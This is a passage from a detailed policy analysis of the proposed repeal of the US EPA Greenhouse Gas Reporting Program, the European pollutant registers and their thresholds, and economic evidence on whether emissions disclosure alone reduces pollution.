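Because the programme does not require anyone to cut emissions, EPA assumed in its cost estimate that ending it would not change emissions, and assigned no monetary value to any lost benefits. It mentioned possible effects on policymaking, transparency and market efficiency but did not quantify them. Its estimate of net savings therefore equals its estimate of total savings, which in effect values the data at zero. ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026* quotes EPA as saying that the programme "has no material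 impact on improving human health and the environment".

Almost any reporting-only rule would do badly under this method. The main benefit of such a rule is better decisions, which are hard to value in advance and may come years after companies have paid to report. An analyst who counts the cost of reporting but leaves out the value of the data will nearly always find that repeal saves money.

The legal argument also gives an agency some control over whether its data have a purpose, because withdrawing a standard removes one use for the reports. In February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, EPA repealed its 2009 formal determination that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger public health and welfare. In September it repealed most of the carbon standards for power plants. EPA now has fewer rules it can cite as a reason to collect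 greenhouse gas data than it had when it made the proposal.

If courts accepted the 2025 reading, companies would have more reason to fear that reporting leads to regulation. EPA would find it harder to justify an annual reporting rule by saying that it wanted several years of data before deciding whether to act. It might instead have to show that it already intended to regulate the industry.

### The case for repeal

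Section 114 still needs some limit. If the possibility of future regulation were enough, EPA could require almost any business to report almost any emission every year without ever deciding what to do with the data. Under the 2009 reading, EPA had no deadline for deciding. After fifteen years, a factory owner can reasonably ask why the agency needs another annual report to decide whether to set a standard.

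The programme's record in many of the smaller categories supports this complaint. A request written for a particular rule can also cover the relevant equipment and costs, while a GHGRP report mainly contains emissions and the inputs used to calculate them.

One could also argue that each user of the data should have to justify collecting it. EPA suggests that it could collect figures on refrigerant gases under the law that limits them, and that states could collect their own data under state law. That would let each weigh the cost of reporting against the benefit of a particular programme. But companies might have to file several slightly different reports for the same plant, which would reduce the savings for those that operate in many states.

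Tax credits are a harder case because existing Treasury rules for the stored-carbon credit and others depend on EPA's work. The regulations for another energy tax credit refer to a table of fuel values in subpart C, and the Treasury's explanation of its clean hydrogen credit rules refers to subpart W. EPA acknowledges that the Treasury may need to amend its rules. Companies could face a gap in the rules if EPA deleted its provisions before the Treasury had replacements ready, even if moving the work to the Treasury made sense in the long run.

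EPA considered less frequent reports, fewer required details and a voluntary programme. It rejected all these options, largely because it thought section 114 did not support them or other sources could supply the data. It also said voluntary reporting could leave gaps and would be harder to verify. As a partial substitute, EPA pointed to a federal survey of manufacturers' energy use, conducted every four years. It conceded that the survey has less detail and omits some emission sources. The survey also covers only a sample of manufacturers, so it can't provide a figure for every large plant.

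There is a good practical case for collecting less data from most of the smaller industries, but EPA could act on it without accepting that it lacks the power to collect the data. A rule that expired after five years unless EPA found a use for the reports would have addressed the complaint about pointless paperwork while keeping the option of gathering annual data before a decision.

### Who asked EPA to keep the programme

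EPA received more than 50,000 comments by the November 2025 deadline. Some came from businesses that wanted the agency to keep all or part of the programme. According to the National Law Review, they said the data helped them comply with foreign legal requirements and show that US businesses have low carbon intensity, meaning low emissions per unit of output.

EPA notes that companies could go on measuring their emissions without the programme. But a company that wants to show its gas or steel is cleaner than a competitor's also needs comparable figures from the competitor, which has little reason to volunteer them if they look bad. A mandatory programme provides those figures and makes false reporting illegal.

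Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, also urged EPA to withdraw the proposal. A law-firm alert in the National Law Review says they were concerned about investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of US energy exports. These are commercial reasons for keeping the reports, and a senator could hold them without wanting any new limit on emissions.

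DeSmog's investigation found that support in the oil and gas industry for keeping the programme did not necessarily extend to its newest requirements. The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, asked for more time to file, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*. None of the comments EPA received on the filing deadline opposed an extension.

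The argument about exports has become less urgent since the companies made it. The EU had planned to require importers of oil, gas and coal to report methane emissions from January 2027. Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* reports that EU governments and the European Parliament have agreed to move the start to January 2029, after the United States pressed for a delay. EPA's suspension would continue past that date, so a US exporter that had planned to use its federal reports as evidence would need another source for emissions from 2029 to 2033.

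### Two extensions and a lawsuit

EPA first hoped to finish the rule by March 2026 and proposed moving the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 10 June. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it further, to 30 October. EPA then expected to finish the main rule by July, which would leave companies about three months to prepare reports if they still had to file them.

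EPA had not issued a final rule by the end of July. In October, EPA (2026) announced a second extension, to 10 March 2027. This time it changed the deadline before asking for comments, which federal law allows when an agency has good cause, and then opened a 45-day comment period.

EPA's main reasons, according to the National Law Review alert, were that it needed more time to consider the comments and could not get its reporting software ready by the end of October. In March 2025, EPA had already extended the deadline for 2024 data by two months because it had not yet launched the software, according to Jones Day's *2024 GHG Reporting Deadline Extended*.

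The legal duty to report has little effect while EPA cannot receive the reports. Staff losses may be part of the cause. Since January 2025 the agency has lost nearly a quarter of its workforce and reorganised the office that runs the programme.

On 22 October 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project challenged the latest deadline extension in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A challenge to the repeal itself would have to wait for a final rule, which EPA had not issued by early November. Its Administrator, Lee Zeldin, reportedly said in October that the agency had not settled even the preliminary scope of the rule.

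For now, companies still bear most of the programme's cost, while the public gets no new data. Operators must still file reports for 2025 and 2026, so they have to keep collecting the information. The 2026 reports are due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the 2025 reports. EPA normally publishes the data seven or eight months after the deadline, so the public may not see the 2025 figures until October or November 2027, a year later than usual.

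### What the states did

EPA counts about 20 states with their own greenhouse gas reporting programmes, some of which use federal rules, data or software. If EPA deletes the federal methods, Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota face risks similar to New Jersey's, according to the National Law Review. Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington have provisions that protect their rules from federal changes.

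Colorado's experience shows that legal protection may not be enough. Its reporting programme had long relied on EPA's software, which was not ready for the 2025 data, so the state produced its own workbooks and reporting form and kept its October deadline. EPA had suggested this kind of separation in its proposal, but Colorado had to make it before EPA decided whether to end the federal programme.

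Washington State expanded its programme in September 2026. Electric power suppliers previously had to report only if their emissions reached 10,000 tonnes CO2e. Starting with 2027 emissions, they must report any amount above zero. California also updated its reporting rules for facilities and approved the first rules for a separate law that requires covered companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy.

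New York adopted its programme partly to guard against a federal rollback, but the programme has run into delays. The first reports are due on 1 June 2027, and the state has said it will not enforce that deadline until the end of the year. It also plans to amend the rules after the legislature changed the state's climate law in May 2026.

Opponents have challenged the New York programme in court. A federal court dismissed one case, *Iowa v. James*, in August 2026 because it lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Later that month, a trade group for fuel and petrochemical manufacturers sued, arguing that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state's reporting rules. The two sides have paused that case until April 2027 and agreed to limit some reporting of emissions from outside the state.

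If both the trade group's argument and EPA's succeeded, the Clean Air Act would stop New York from requiring these annual reports and would not give EPA the power to require them either.

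## The European registers: thresholds, coverage and later use

A treaty obliges the EU to keep a public register of industrial pollution, so the European Commission could not end it by reinterpreting a statute, which is how EPA proposes to end most of the GHGRP. The European register also has a separate threshold for each pollutant, whereas the GHGRP has a single threshold of 25,000 tonnes CO2e.

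### From EPER to the Industrial Emissions Portal

Registers of this kind go back to the American TRI, but the first European one was based on a permit law, Directive 96/61/EC. The directive required large industrial plants to have permits and member states to compile inventories of the plants' main emissions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 July 2000* (2000) used the inventory requirement to create the European Pollutant Emission Register (EPER). The European Commission's *Commission adopts plans for a pollution register* (2000), a press release from the same week, forecast that EPER would cover 50 pollutants from about 20,000 facilities.

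Far fewer facilities reported. *EPER Review Report 2004* (Pulles, Kuenen and colleagues, 2007) counted 9,227 in the first round, which covered 2001 emissions, and 11,417 in the second, which covered 2004 emissions and included nine more countries. The report is one of the official reviews that EPER's founding decision required.

In May 2003 the EU and most of its member states signed a UN protocol on pollutant registers in Kyiv. The protocol follows the same principles as EPER, according to the preamble of the regulation that replaced EPER (European Union (2006)), but covers more pollutants, more activities and releases to land. EPER covered too little for the EU to ratify the protocol, so the European Commission (2004) proposed a larger register. Parliament and the Council adopted the proposal as Regulation 166/2006, which created the E-PRTR. Operators have reported to it every year since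 2007.

A third set of rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024), will replace the E-PRTR starting with data for 2027. It widens what operators must report and gives the Industrial Emissions Portal its own legal basis. The Commission and the European Environment Agency, which runs the EU's environmental databases, launched that website in June 2021. Member states have eleven months after the end of each year to send in the data, and the Commission has one more month to publish them, so the first reports under the new rules should be public by the end of 2028.

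| Rules | Years covered | Pollutants | What operators report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPER | 2001 and 2004 | 50 | Releases to air and water |
| E-PRTR | Every year, 2007 to 2026 | 91 | Also releases to land and waste sent off site |
| Industrial Emissions Portal | Every year from 2027 | 94 when adopted | Also water, energy and raw materials used, production volume and operating hours |

### How one plant meets the thresholds

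An operator has to apply two tests. A plant passes the capacity test if it carries out a listed activity on a large enough scale. It passes the release test for a pollutant if it released more of that pollutant that year than the threshold allows without reporting. The operator repeats the release test for every pollutant on the list, separately for air, water and land. A plant that passes the capacity test must also report if it sends more than 2 tonnes of hazardous waste or 2,000 tonnes of other waste off site in a year.

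Capacity thresholds use whatever measure suits the activity. For power stations, the European Parliament and Council set the E-PRTR threshold at 50 megawatts (MW) of heat input, the rate at which a plant can burn fuel. Oil refineries report whatever their size. IEEP (2022), a guide from an environmental policy institute, lists other thresholds, including 25 hectares for quarries and, for shipyards, the capacity to handle ships 100 metres long. A plant's capacity rarely changes, so most small operators, unlike those near the US threshold, can tell without measuring anything that the rules do not apply to them.

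The release thresholds vary widely by pollutant. For releases to air, the European Parliament and Council set annual thresholds of 100,000 tonnes for CO2, 100 tonnes for methane, 100 tonnes for nitrogen oxides (NOx), 10 tonnes for ammonia, 10 kilograms for mercury and 0.1 grams for dioxins. The 2024 regulation kept all of these values.

A hypothetical gas-fired power station has a heat input of 300 MW, well above the capacity threshold. In one year it runs at full load for 3,000 hours and burns 900,000 megawatt-hours of gas, or 3.24 million gigajoules. In this example, each gigajoule produces 56 kilograms of CO2, 25 grams of NOx and 1 gram of methane. The next year the station runs for 4,000 hours.

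| Release to air | Threshold (tonnes) | 3,000 hours (tonnes) | 4,000 hours (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CO2 | 100,000 | 181,000, reported | 242,000, reported |
| NOx | 100 | 81, not reported | 108, reported |
| Methane | 100 | 3, not reported | 4, not reported |

The station reports only CO2 in the first year, and CO2 and NOx in the second. In the register, its NOx goes from no entry to 108 tonnes, although its emissions rose by 27 tonnes.

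The capacity test can exclude a plant with large releases. A coal boiler with a heat input of 45 MW that ran all year would produce about 135,000 tonnes of CO2. That is well over the release threshold, but the E-PRTR would not require a report if the boiler were the only plant on its site. The new rules extend reporting to combustion plants of 20 MW or more.

The European thresholds for greenhouse gases are also inconsistent as measures of warming. With a global warming potential of 28, the 100-tonne threshold for methane equals 2,800 tonnes CO2e, far below the 100,000 tonnes for CO2. A European landfill that emits 150 tonnes of methane has to report, while an American landfill with the same emissions, equal to 4,200 tonnes CO2e, does not. A factory that emits 90,000 tonnes of CO2 and little else has to report in the United States but not in Europe. Each European threshold makes sense as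 a way to catch most of one pollutant, but together they would be a poor basis for a carbon price.

The 2024 regulation also changes the unit of reporting. The E-PRTR applies the tests to a whole facility, whereas the new regulation applies them to each installation, meaning a technical unit and whatever is directly connected to it. Two separate units on the same site that each release 60 tonnes of NOx exceed the 100-tonne threshold together but not individually. To avoid losing such cases, the regulation keeps installations in the register if their site as a whole meets the conditions, until the Commission revises the thresholds.

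### What the 90% target measures

The Commission set the EPER thresholds so that reports would include about 90% of the emissions from each listed industrial activity. Emissions from cars, homes and unlisted industries are not part of the total against which this share is measured. The 2024 regulation wrote the target into EU law by empowering the Commission to set thresholds that capture at least 90% of each pollutant from the listed activities, and to set them at zero for especially hazardous substances.

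Checking this target is difficult because nobody reports the emissions below the threshold. Pulles and colleagues estimated them from the pattern among the plants that did report. They sorted the facilities from largest to smallest, added up their emissions one by one and fitted a curve to the running total:

y = a × (1 − e^(−b × x^c))

Here *y* is the combined emissions of the *x* largest facilities, and *b* and *c* determine how quickly the curve flattens. As *x* grows, the curve approaches *a*, the estimated combined emissions of all facilities, including those that didn't report.

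For CO2 in 2004, the fitted values were *a* = 2,040 million tonnes, *b* = 0.0262 and *c* = 0.633. With these values, the 100 largest facilities account for 38% of the total, the largest 1,000 for 87% and the largest 2,000 for 96%. Facilities had reported 1,962 million tonnes, so the estimated coverage was also 96%. The same method gave these results for other pollutants:

| Pollutant | Coverage of listed activities, 2001 | Coverage of listed activities, 2004 |
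| --- | --- | --- |
| CO2 to air | 96% | 96% |
| NOx to air | 97% | 97% |
| Methane to air | 95% | 94% |
| Fine particles (PM10) to air | 92% | 91% |
| Arsenic to air | 97% | 88% |
| Ammonia to air | 35% | 61% |
| Nitrogen to water | 90% | 85% |
| Phosphorus to water | 89% | 80% |
| Organotin compounds to water | 71% | 74% |

Pulles and colleagues concluded that the thresholds generally met the target, and that ammonia was the only large exception. That seems fair for the main combustion gases, where the curve fits well and barely changes shape between the two rounds. The figures for other pollutants are less trustworthy, because the method assumes that small plants follow the same pattern as large ones.

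Carbon monoxide is the clearest example of how a combined coverage figure can mislead. Its estimated coverage was 102%, which is impossible. When the reviewers separated metal works from everything else, they got 99% for the metal works and 79% for the rest. A few dozen metal works release so much carbon monoxide that they had determined the shape of the whole curve, which masked the substantial gap elsewhere.

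A single plant can also change a coverage estimate. A steelworks in Slovakia reported more than 36% of the arsenic released to air in 2004. Excluding it raises the estimated coverage of arsenic from 88% to 92%, which would meet the target. The reviewers sensibly did not propose a new threshold on that evidence.

### Why half the ammonia was missing

Pig and poultry farms produce most of the ammonia in the register. The 2004 reports covered an estimated 53% of their emissions, compared with 97% for all other activities that release ammonia.

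Part of the gap arises because farms had to pass both a capacity test and a release test before they had to report. Under EPER, a pig farm passed the capacity test if it had more than 2,000 places for fattening pigs. If each pig releases 3 kilograms of ammonia a year, a farm just above that size releases about 6 tonnes, which is below the 10-tonne release threshold. It would need more than 3,300 pigs before it had to report. Roughly 16,000 pig and poultry farms were large enough to need permits in 2004, but only 3,576 reported ammonia.

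A lower threshold would have brought in more farms, but Pulles and colleagues estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 would have to report to reach 90% coverage, including some too small to need a permit. A couple of thousand facilities account for nearly all the CO2 from the listed activities, while livestock ammonia emissions come from a great many farms of fairly similar size.

Missing reports were also a problem, and lowering the threshold would not fix it. Luxembourg, Hungary and Norway reported no pig or poultry farms, and Austria, Greece, Italy and Poland reported only a few. The missing farms were probably not all small, so the 53% estimate is based on a biased sample. A separate EU projection, for a slightly different group of countries, put ammonia from pig and poultry farms at 426,000 tonnes. Farms had reported 94,000 tonnes, or 22% of that.

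### Industrial and national totals

The European Environment Agency prepared a second check for the same review, which compares the reports with the inventories that governments compile from fuel statistics and other national data. This avoids guessing the shape of a curve, but it uses different totals. For CO2 in 2004, the result depends heavily on which total one picks:

| Total used | CO2 coverage in 2004 |
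| --- | --- |
| Estimated emissions from the listed activities | 96% |
| All industrial emissions in the national inventories | 79% |
| All national emissions, including transport and homes | 48% |

The 90% target applies to the listed activities, so the 48% figure does not mean that the register failed. The gap between 96% and 79% is more informative. The Agency attributed perhaps 5 to 10 percentage points of the missing industrial emissions to plants below the thresholds, and about 10 more to differences in how the two systems classify sources. Some countries had probably also left out some of their large plants.

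Coverage varied widely between countries. The reports covered 8% of industrial CO2 in Slovakia, 23% in Lithuania and 100% in the best country. EPER's 50 MW threshold for combustion plants, which the E-PRTR kept, partly explains Slovakia's figure. The EU's carbon market includes combustion plants from 20 MW, and those between 20 and 50 MW produced 43.5% of carbon-market emissions in Slovakia, compared with only 2.9% across the EU. Even so, more than half of Slovakia's carbon-market emissions came from larger plants, so missing reports must account for much of the gap.

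The same data suggest that the new 20 MW threshold will add little CO2 in most countries. Plants of 20 to 50 MW were 34% of the installations in the carbon market. Including them increases the number of installations by about half but combined emissions by only 3%. Many of these plants will still not report CO2. A gas-fired plant just under 50 MW releases about 88,000 tonnes even if it runs all year, which is below the release threshold. The change matters more for coal plants and for older boilers with high emissions of NOx or dust.

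### Plants that enter and leave the register

Of the 9,227 facilities in the 2001 data, only 5,809 (63%) appear in the 2004 data under the same national identification number. Some of the others had closed or fallen below every threshold, but some countries had also changed how they identified facilities, so fewer than 37% had actually left the register.

These changes can badly distort trends. The totals in the register rose between the two rounds partly because nine countries had joined. For a fairer comparison, Pulles and colleagues looked only at facilities that had reported the same pollutant both times:

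| Release to air, 2001 to 2004 | Change in the register's total | Change at facilities that reported both times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOx | +25% | 0% |
| Methane | +6% | −16% |
| Ammonia | +13% | −5% |
| Fine particles (PM10) | +43% | +8% |

The comparison of the same facilities is also biased. It leaves out, for example, a plant that cut its NOx from 150 tonnes to 50, because that plant no longer had to report NOx in 2004. If many plants made such cuts, the real reduction was larger than the table shows.

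The US programme limits this problem by requiring a facility that falls below the threshold to keep reporting for several years. The European Union adopted a lighter requirement in 2024. Operators who still file a report must declare which of their releases are below the threshold, so readers can now distinguish these from releases the operator forgot to report. Operators don't have to give the figure, so a release of 99 tonnes of NOx looks the same as one of 20 tonnes. Member states may also collect the declaration once instead of every year.

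### What a register adds to a permit

The European Commission (2013) described the E-PRTR's thresholds as aimed at the major sources of industrial pollution, notably activities under the permit directive. Plants covered by that directive already send monitoring results to the authorities that issue their permits. The register puts annual releases from all these plants in one public database, where residents can look up a nearby plant and regulators can compare their refineries with those in other countries.

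The register covers a few activities that fall outside the permit directive or that need a permit only at a larger size. An annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) mentions both groups. For them, the E-PRTR's thresholds are closer to reporting-only, although national laws may still limit their releases.

The public used the first register. Visits to the EPER website rose from about 20,000 a month to between 60,000 and 70,000 after the 2004 data appeared. In a short survey answered by 73 visitors, about a third called themselves interested citizens, about 40% called themselves experts, and one in six wanted to know about a particular facility. These shares are rough because the sample was small. The register lacked some information that residents might want. Belgium, for example, kept the names and street addresses of all its pig and poultry farms confidential.

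Readers of the register cannot easily tell whether a plant complies with its permit. Permits for combustion plants usually limit the concentration of a pollutant in the exhaust gas, for instance in milligrams per cubic metre, while the register gives the total released in kilograms a year. The hypothetical gas-fired station released a third more NOx in its second year because it ran for a third longer. The concentration of NOx in its exhaust was no higher, so it could have met its permit in both years.

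Operating hours would make that clear, since 81 tonnes over 3,000 hours and 108 tonnes over 4,000 hours both come to 27 kilograms of NOx an hour. The 2024 regulation requires operators to report their operating hours and production volume, though member states can withhold such figures from the public as confidential. The European Environment Agency has built a database that links facilities in the register to permitted installations, so readers can find both sets of records for the same site.

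### Damage costs and the permit rules

The best-known use of the register is the Agency's series of estimates of the harm that industrial air pollution does. The method multiplies each facility's reported tonnage by an estimated cost per tonne, which covers effects such as early deaths, illness and lost crops:

damage = Σ (tonnes of pollutant *i* × cost per tonne of pollutant *i*)

In a 2014 report, the Agency estimated that 14,325 facilities caused between €59 billion and €189 billion of damage in 2012. The range is wide mainly because economists value early deaths in different ways. Half the damage came from 147 facilities, or about 1% of the total. Identifying that share required a separate figure for each facility, which national inventories do not provide.

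The ranking of plants is more reliable than the total in euros, since the choice of how to value a death affects all plants. The ranking is still approximate, because the Agency used average costs for each country. Two power stations in the same country with the same emissions would get similar results even if one were upwind of a city. The estimates also leave out every release below a reporting threshold.

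These figures strengthened the public case for stricter rules on large coal plants, but they did not determine any plant's permit limits. European permit limits depend on what the best available techniques can achieve in each industry. The Commission works this out from detailed data that plants supply for the purpose, because annual tonnages do not show what a particular filter can achieve.

Much the same applies to the 2024 revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive, which had replaced the 1996 permit rules. The European Commission called the E-PRTR the most important tool for tracking how far permitted plants had reduced their pollution, and the register helped officials judge whether the old directive was working. The main changes went further than that evidence. According to *Pollution*, a European Parliament press release on the deal, they include a requirement to apply the strictest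 achievable emission levels and penalties of at least 3% of a company's annual EU turnover.

The revised directive also extends coverage to mines and battery factories. Large mines had been reporting to the E-PRTR, so their data could have informed that choice. Battery making was not on the E-PRTR's activity list, and the large European factories were mostly new or still planned, so legislators added them without a comparable record of releases. On the available evidence, the register served as background to the revision, as GHGRP data did for the American landfill rule. It is hard to identify a provision that would have changed if the reported tonnages had been somewhat higher or lower.

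### How the register changed itself

Experience with the register had a clearer effect on the register's own design. In 2017 the Commission published its *REFIT evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 166/2006* alongside a progress report. The European Parliament's summary of that report lists several proposed improvements, including closer links with other environmental reporting and more context for the figures, such as the level of activity at each plant.

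The 2021 portal supplied many of the links, and the 2024 regulation added the context. The regulation also gives operators less freedom to choose between measurement, calculation and estimation. They must now measure where practicable, calculate where measurement isn't practicable, and estimate only as a last resort. In these cases, legislators changed the reporting rules in response to weaknesses people had found in the data, but the changes didn't require any plant to emit less.

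The 2024 regulation kept the 10-tonne threshold for ammonia, seventeen years after Pulles and colleagues found that the reports missed about half the emissions from large farms. It allows member states to calculate releases on behalf of livestock and fish farms, which might lack the means to do it well. A government that knows how many animals each farm keeps can multiply by a standard factor per animal. That could account for much of the missing ammonia cheaply, but if a farm installed better housing for its pigs, its calculated emissions would not fall unless the factors accounted for the housing.

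The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would exempt livestock and fish farms from reporting their use of water, energy and raw materials. Governments that can get data on waste, production volume and operating hours elsewhere could excuse the farms from reporting those too. The Commission estimated the savings at €70 million and expected a negligible effect on the environment. According to *Forenkling av miljølovgivningen*, a page on Europalov, which tracks EU law in Norwegian, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 24 June 2026, and talks with Parliament were under way in October.

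The proposal would keep the duty to report ammonia, and most farms' information on raw materials would do little to help control pollution. Choosing the threshold is harder. The 2024 regulation required the Commission to revise the list of pollutants and thresholds by the end of 2025, with a goal of 90% coverage. Meeting that goal for ammonia would probably require reports on thousands more farms, just as the Commission is trying to reduce their paperwork. The most obvious way to increase coverage while reducing paperwork is to let governments do the calculations.

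## Whether reporting alone changes emissions

Data from the GHGRP and the E-PRTR rarely determined a later emission limit. Publishing the data could still have reduced pollution if companies emit less when the public can see their figures. EPA assumed in its 2025 proposal that publication has no such effect. Economists have studied the question since the 1990s, at first with data from the TRI. Several have found that publication lowers emissions somewhat, but a fall in a register's totals is a poor measure of the size of this effect.

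### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the TRI so that people could find out which toxic chemicals nearby plants released. EPA published the first figures in June 1989.

The TRI's thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not on how much it releases. According to CEI's *Toxics Release Inventory*, a critical briefing from a free-market think tank, a firm with at least 10 employees must report a listed chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year (about 11.3 tonnes), or uses 10,000 pounds in other ways. A plant that uses 9,900 pounds of a cleaning solvent and lets it all evaporate therefore doesn't have to report, while a plant that processes a million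 pounds of a chemical must report even if it releases only ten.

Releases reported to the TRI fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, credited the TRI with a significant voluntary decrease. That effect is hard to establish because all the covered plants began reporting at the same time and few had comparable figures for earlier years. Other policies were also changing. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollutants in 1990, and an international treaty phased out several ozone-depleting solvents on the TRI list.

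Oil refineries' reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop reporting caused. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui looked for the cause by linking refineries' reports to census data on each plant and using differences between state rules. She concluded that the cuts may partly have been a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. For example, a better seal on a storage tank, installed to reduce smog, also keeps in benzene.

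In *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of printed circuit board makers, Bui and a co-author expressed similar doubts about crediting disclosure. They also noted that the national total understates the real fall in releases because EPA has added industries and chemicals to the TRI since 1987.

### Investors and newspapers

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether the first TRI figures told investors anything new. He estimated how each company's share price would have moved with the market on the day of publication and compared this with how it actually moved:

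abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

The data were therefore new to investors, but a fall in share price doesn't show that a company polluted less. Investors may simply have expected clean-up costs or lawsuits. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. This fits the idea that investors put pressure on polluters, although the companies that surprised investors most may also have had the cheapest cuts available.

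Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used the number of newspapers near a plant to study the effect of press attention on 25,523 TRI plants from 1998 to 2009. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions and emitted less. A newspaper can have this effect without publishing anything if managers cut emissions to avoid an article.

### Declines that thresholds create

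As in the European register, plants that fall below a reporting threshold can drop out of the TRI while still polluting. The threshold is 25,000 pounds processed. Suppose four plants each release 10% of the solvent they process, and each processes 10% less in the second year.

| Plant | Processed, year 1 (pounds) | Released, year 1 | Processed, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported release, year 2 |
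| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 4,000 | 36,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| C | 26,000 | 2,600 | 23,400 | 2,340 | None |
| D | 26,000 | 2,600 | 23,400 | 2,340 | None |
| Total | | 29,200 | | 26,280 | 21,600 |

Actual releases fall by 10%, but reported releases fall by 26%. More than 60% of the apparent decline is the 4,680 pounds that Plants C and D together still release.

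Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts, where state law also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use. This usage data helps show which plants were close to the threshold before they stopped reporting. She found that the thresholds could explain up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases. This is an upper estimate, since some of the plants that stopped reporting had probably stopped using the chemical altogether. Even at 40%, the thresholds would not explain most of the decline.

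A company can also stay below a threshold on purpose. The TRI's thresholds apply to each chemical separately, so a plant that uses 12,000 pounds of one solvent could switch to 6,500 pounds each of two others. It would then use more solvent in total and report none of it. Chemical use figures alone would not show whether the company switched to avoid reporting or for a technical reason.

Changes to the rules can distort trends too. In 2001 EPA lowered the TRI threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, which brought in many plants that had been using lead all along. In December 2006 it loosened the rules, letting more plants file a short form that gives no quantities. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* that more than 3,500 facilities could stop publishing any figures as a result. Congress reversed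 the change in 2009.

### The accuracy of the reported figures

The TRI generally lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A plant can therefore report a lower figure just by changing its estimation method, and EPA would have to examine the calculation to find out.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared TRI figures with readings from EPA's air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in measured concentrations. That alone doesn't prove misreporting, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources not in the TRI.

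They also looked at the first digit of each figure. In many sets of numbers that span a wide range, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

share of figures that begin with digit *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so plants may have had more reason to misreport them. Rough guesses can also produce an unusual pattern, so the test is more useful for choosing what to audit than for measuring how much pollution plants left out. As with the methane figures in subpart W, errors distort trends most when they change over time.

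### Factories that could see their competitors' figures

The GHGRP offers better evidence on disclosure than the TRI because plants had to measure their emissions for both 2010 and 2011 before EPA published the first figures on 11 January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used this timing to compare emissions before and after publication.

He compared US plants with Canadian ones, the largest of which had been reporting to their own government since 2004. The sample covered 2010 to 2013 and left out power plants, municipal waste sites and California. After adjusting for differences between plants, trends within each industry and regional gas prices, he found that emissions from US plants fell by 7.9% relative to those from Canadian plants.

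Because the comparison covered only two countries, any other change that affected American plants from 2012 could look like an effect of publication. Tomar therefore also compared American plants with each other. He thought managers were using the reports for "benchmarking", or comparing their own plants with their competitors'. The manager of a cement works, for instance, may know roughly how much cement a local rival sells. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per tonne of cement.

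The timing of publication allowed a test of this idea. In 2012 managers could see their competitors' figures for 2010 but not for 2011. Plants that looked carbon-intensive on the 2010 figures cut their CO2 more in 2012, while the 2011 figures did not help predict the cuts. If inefficient plants had been catching up with the rest of their industry, the more recent figures should have predicted the cuts better.

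Two other results support this. The gap between high and low emitters within US industries narrowed by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure. Plants whose owners often looked up other firms' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other plants did. The evidence that plants copied each other's equipment is weaker, since on average they had no more combustion processes in common in 2013 than in 2010.

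Tomar found little sign that investors were behind the cuts. Plants in states whose senators supported climate legislation reduced their emissions by a further 5%, which suggests that fear of regulation mattered more. Companies may therefore respond less to a reporting-only rule once they are confident that no limit will follow.

### Power plants

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied American coal, oil and gas power plants. It compared plants that reported to the GHGRP with plants that did not, before and after the programme began in 2010. The main sample covered 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018.

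The federal government already published emissions data for both groups, but the data were hard to find and use. The study therefore tests whether making the data more prominent changes what companies do. Yang and colleagues measured each plant's emission rate, the CO₂ it released per megawatt-hour of electricity. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a short summary of the paper, describes the result as a fall in emissions, but a plant with a lower rate can still emit more in total if it generates more power.

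| Group | Change in emission rate after 2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Plants that reported | 7% fall (4% to 10% in other versions of the test) |
| All plants of companies with at least one reporting plant | No significant change |
| Non-reporting plants of those companies | 25% to 56% rise |

Rates fell by about 10% at reporting plants owned by publicly traded companies and by 6% at the others. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shareholder pressure. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the extra fall at plants owned by S&P 500 companies was significant.

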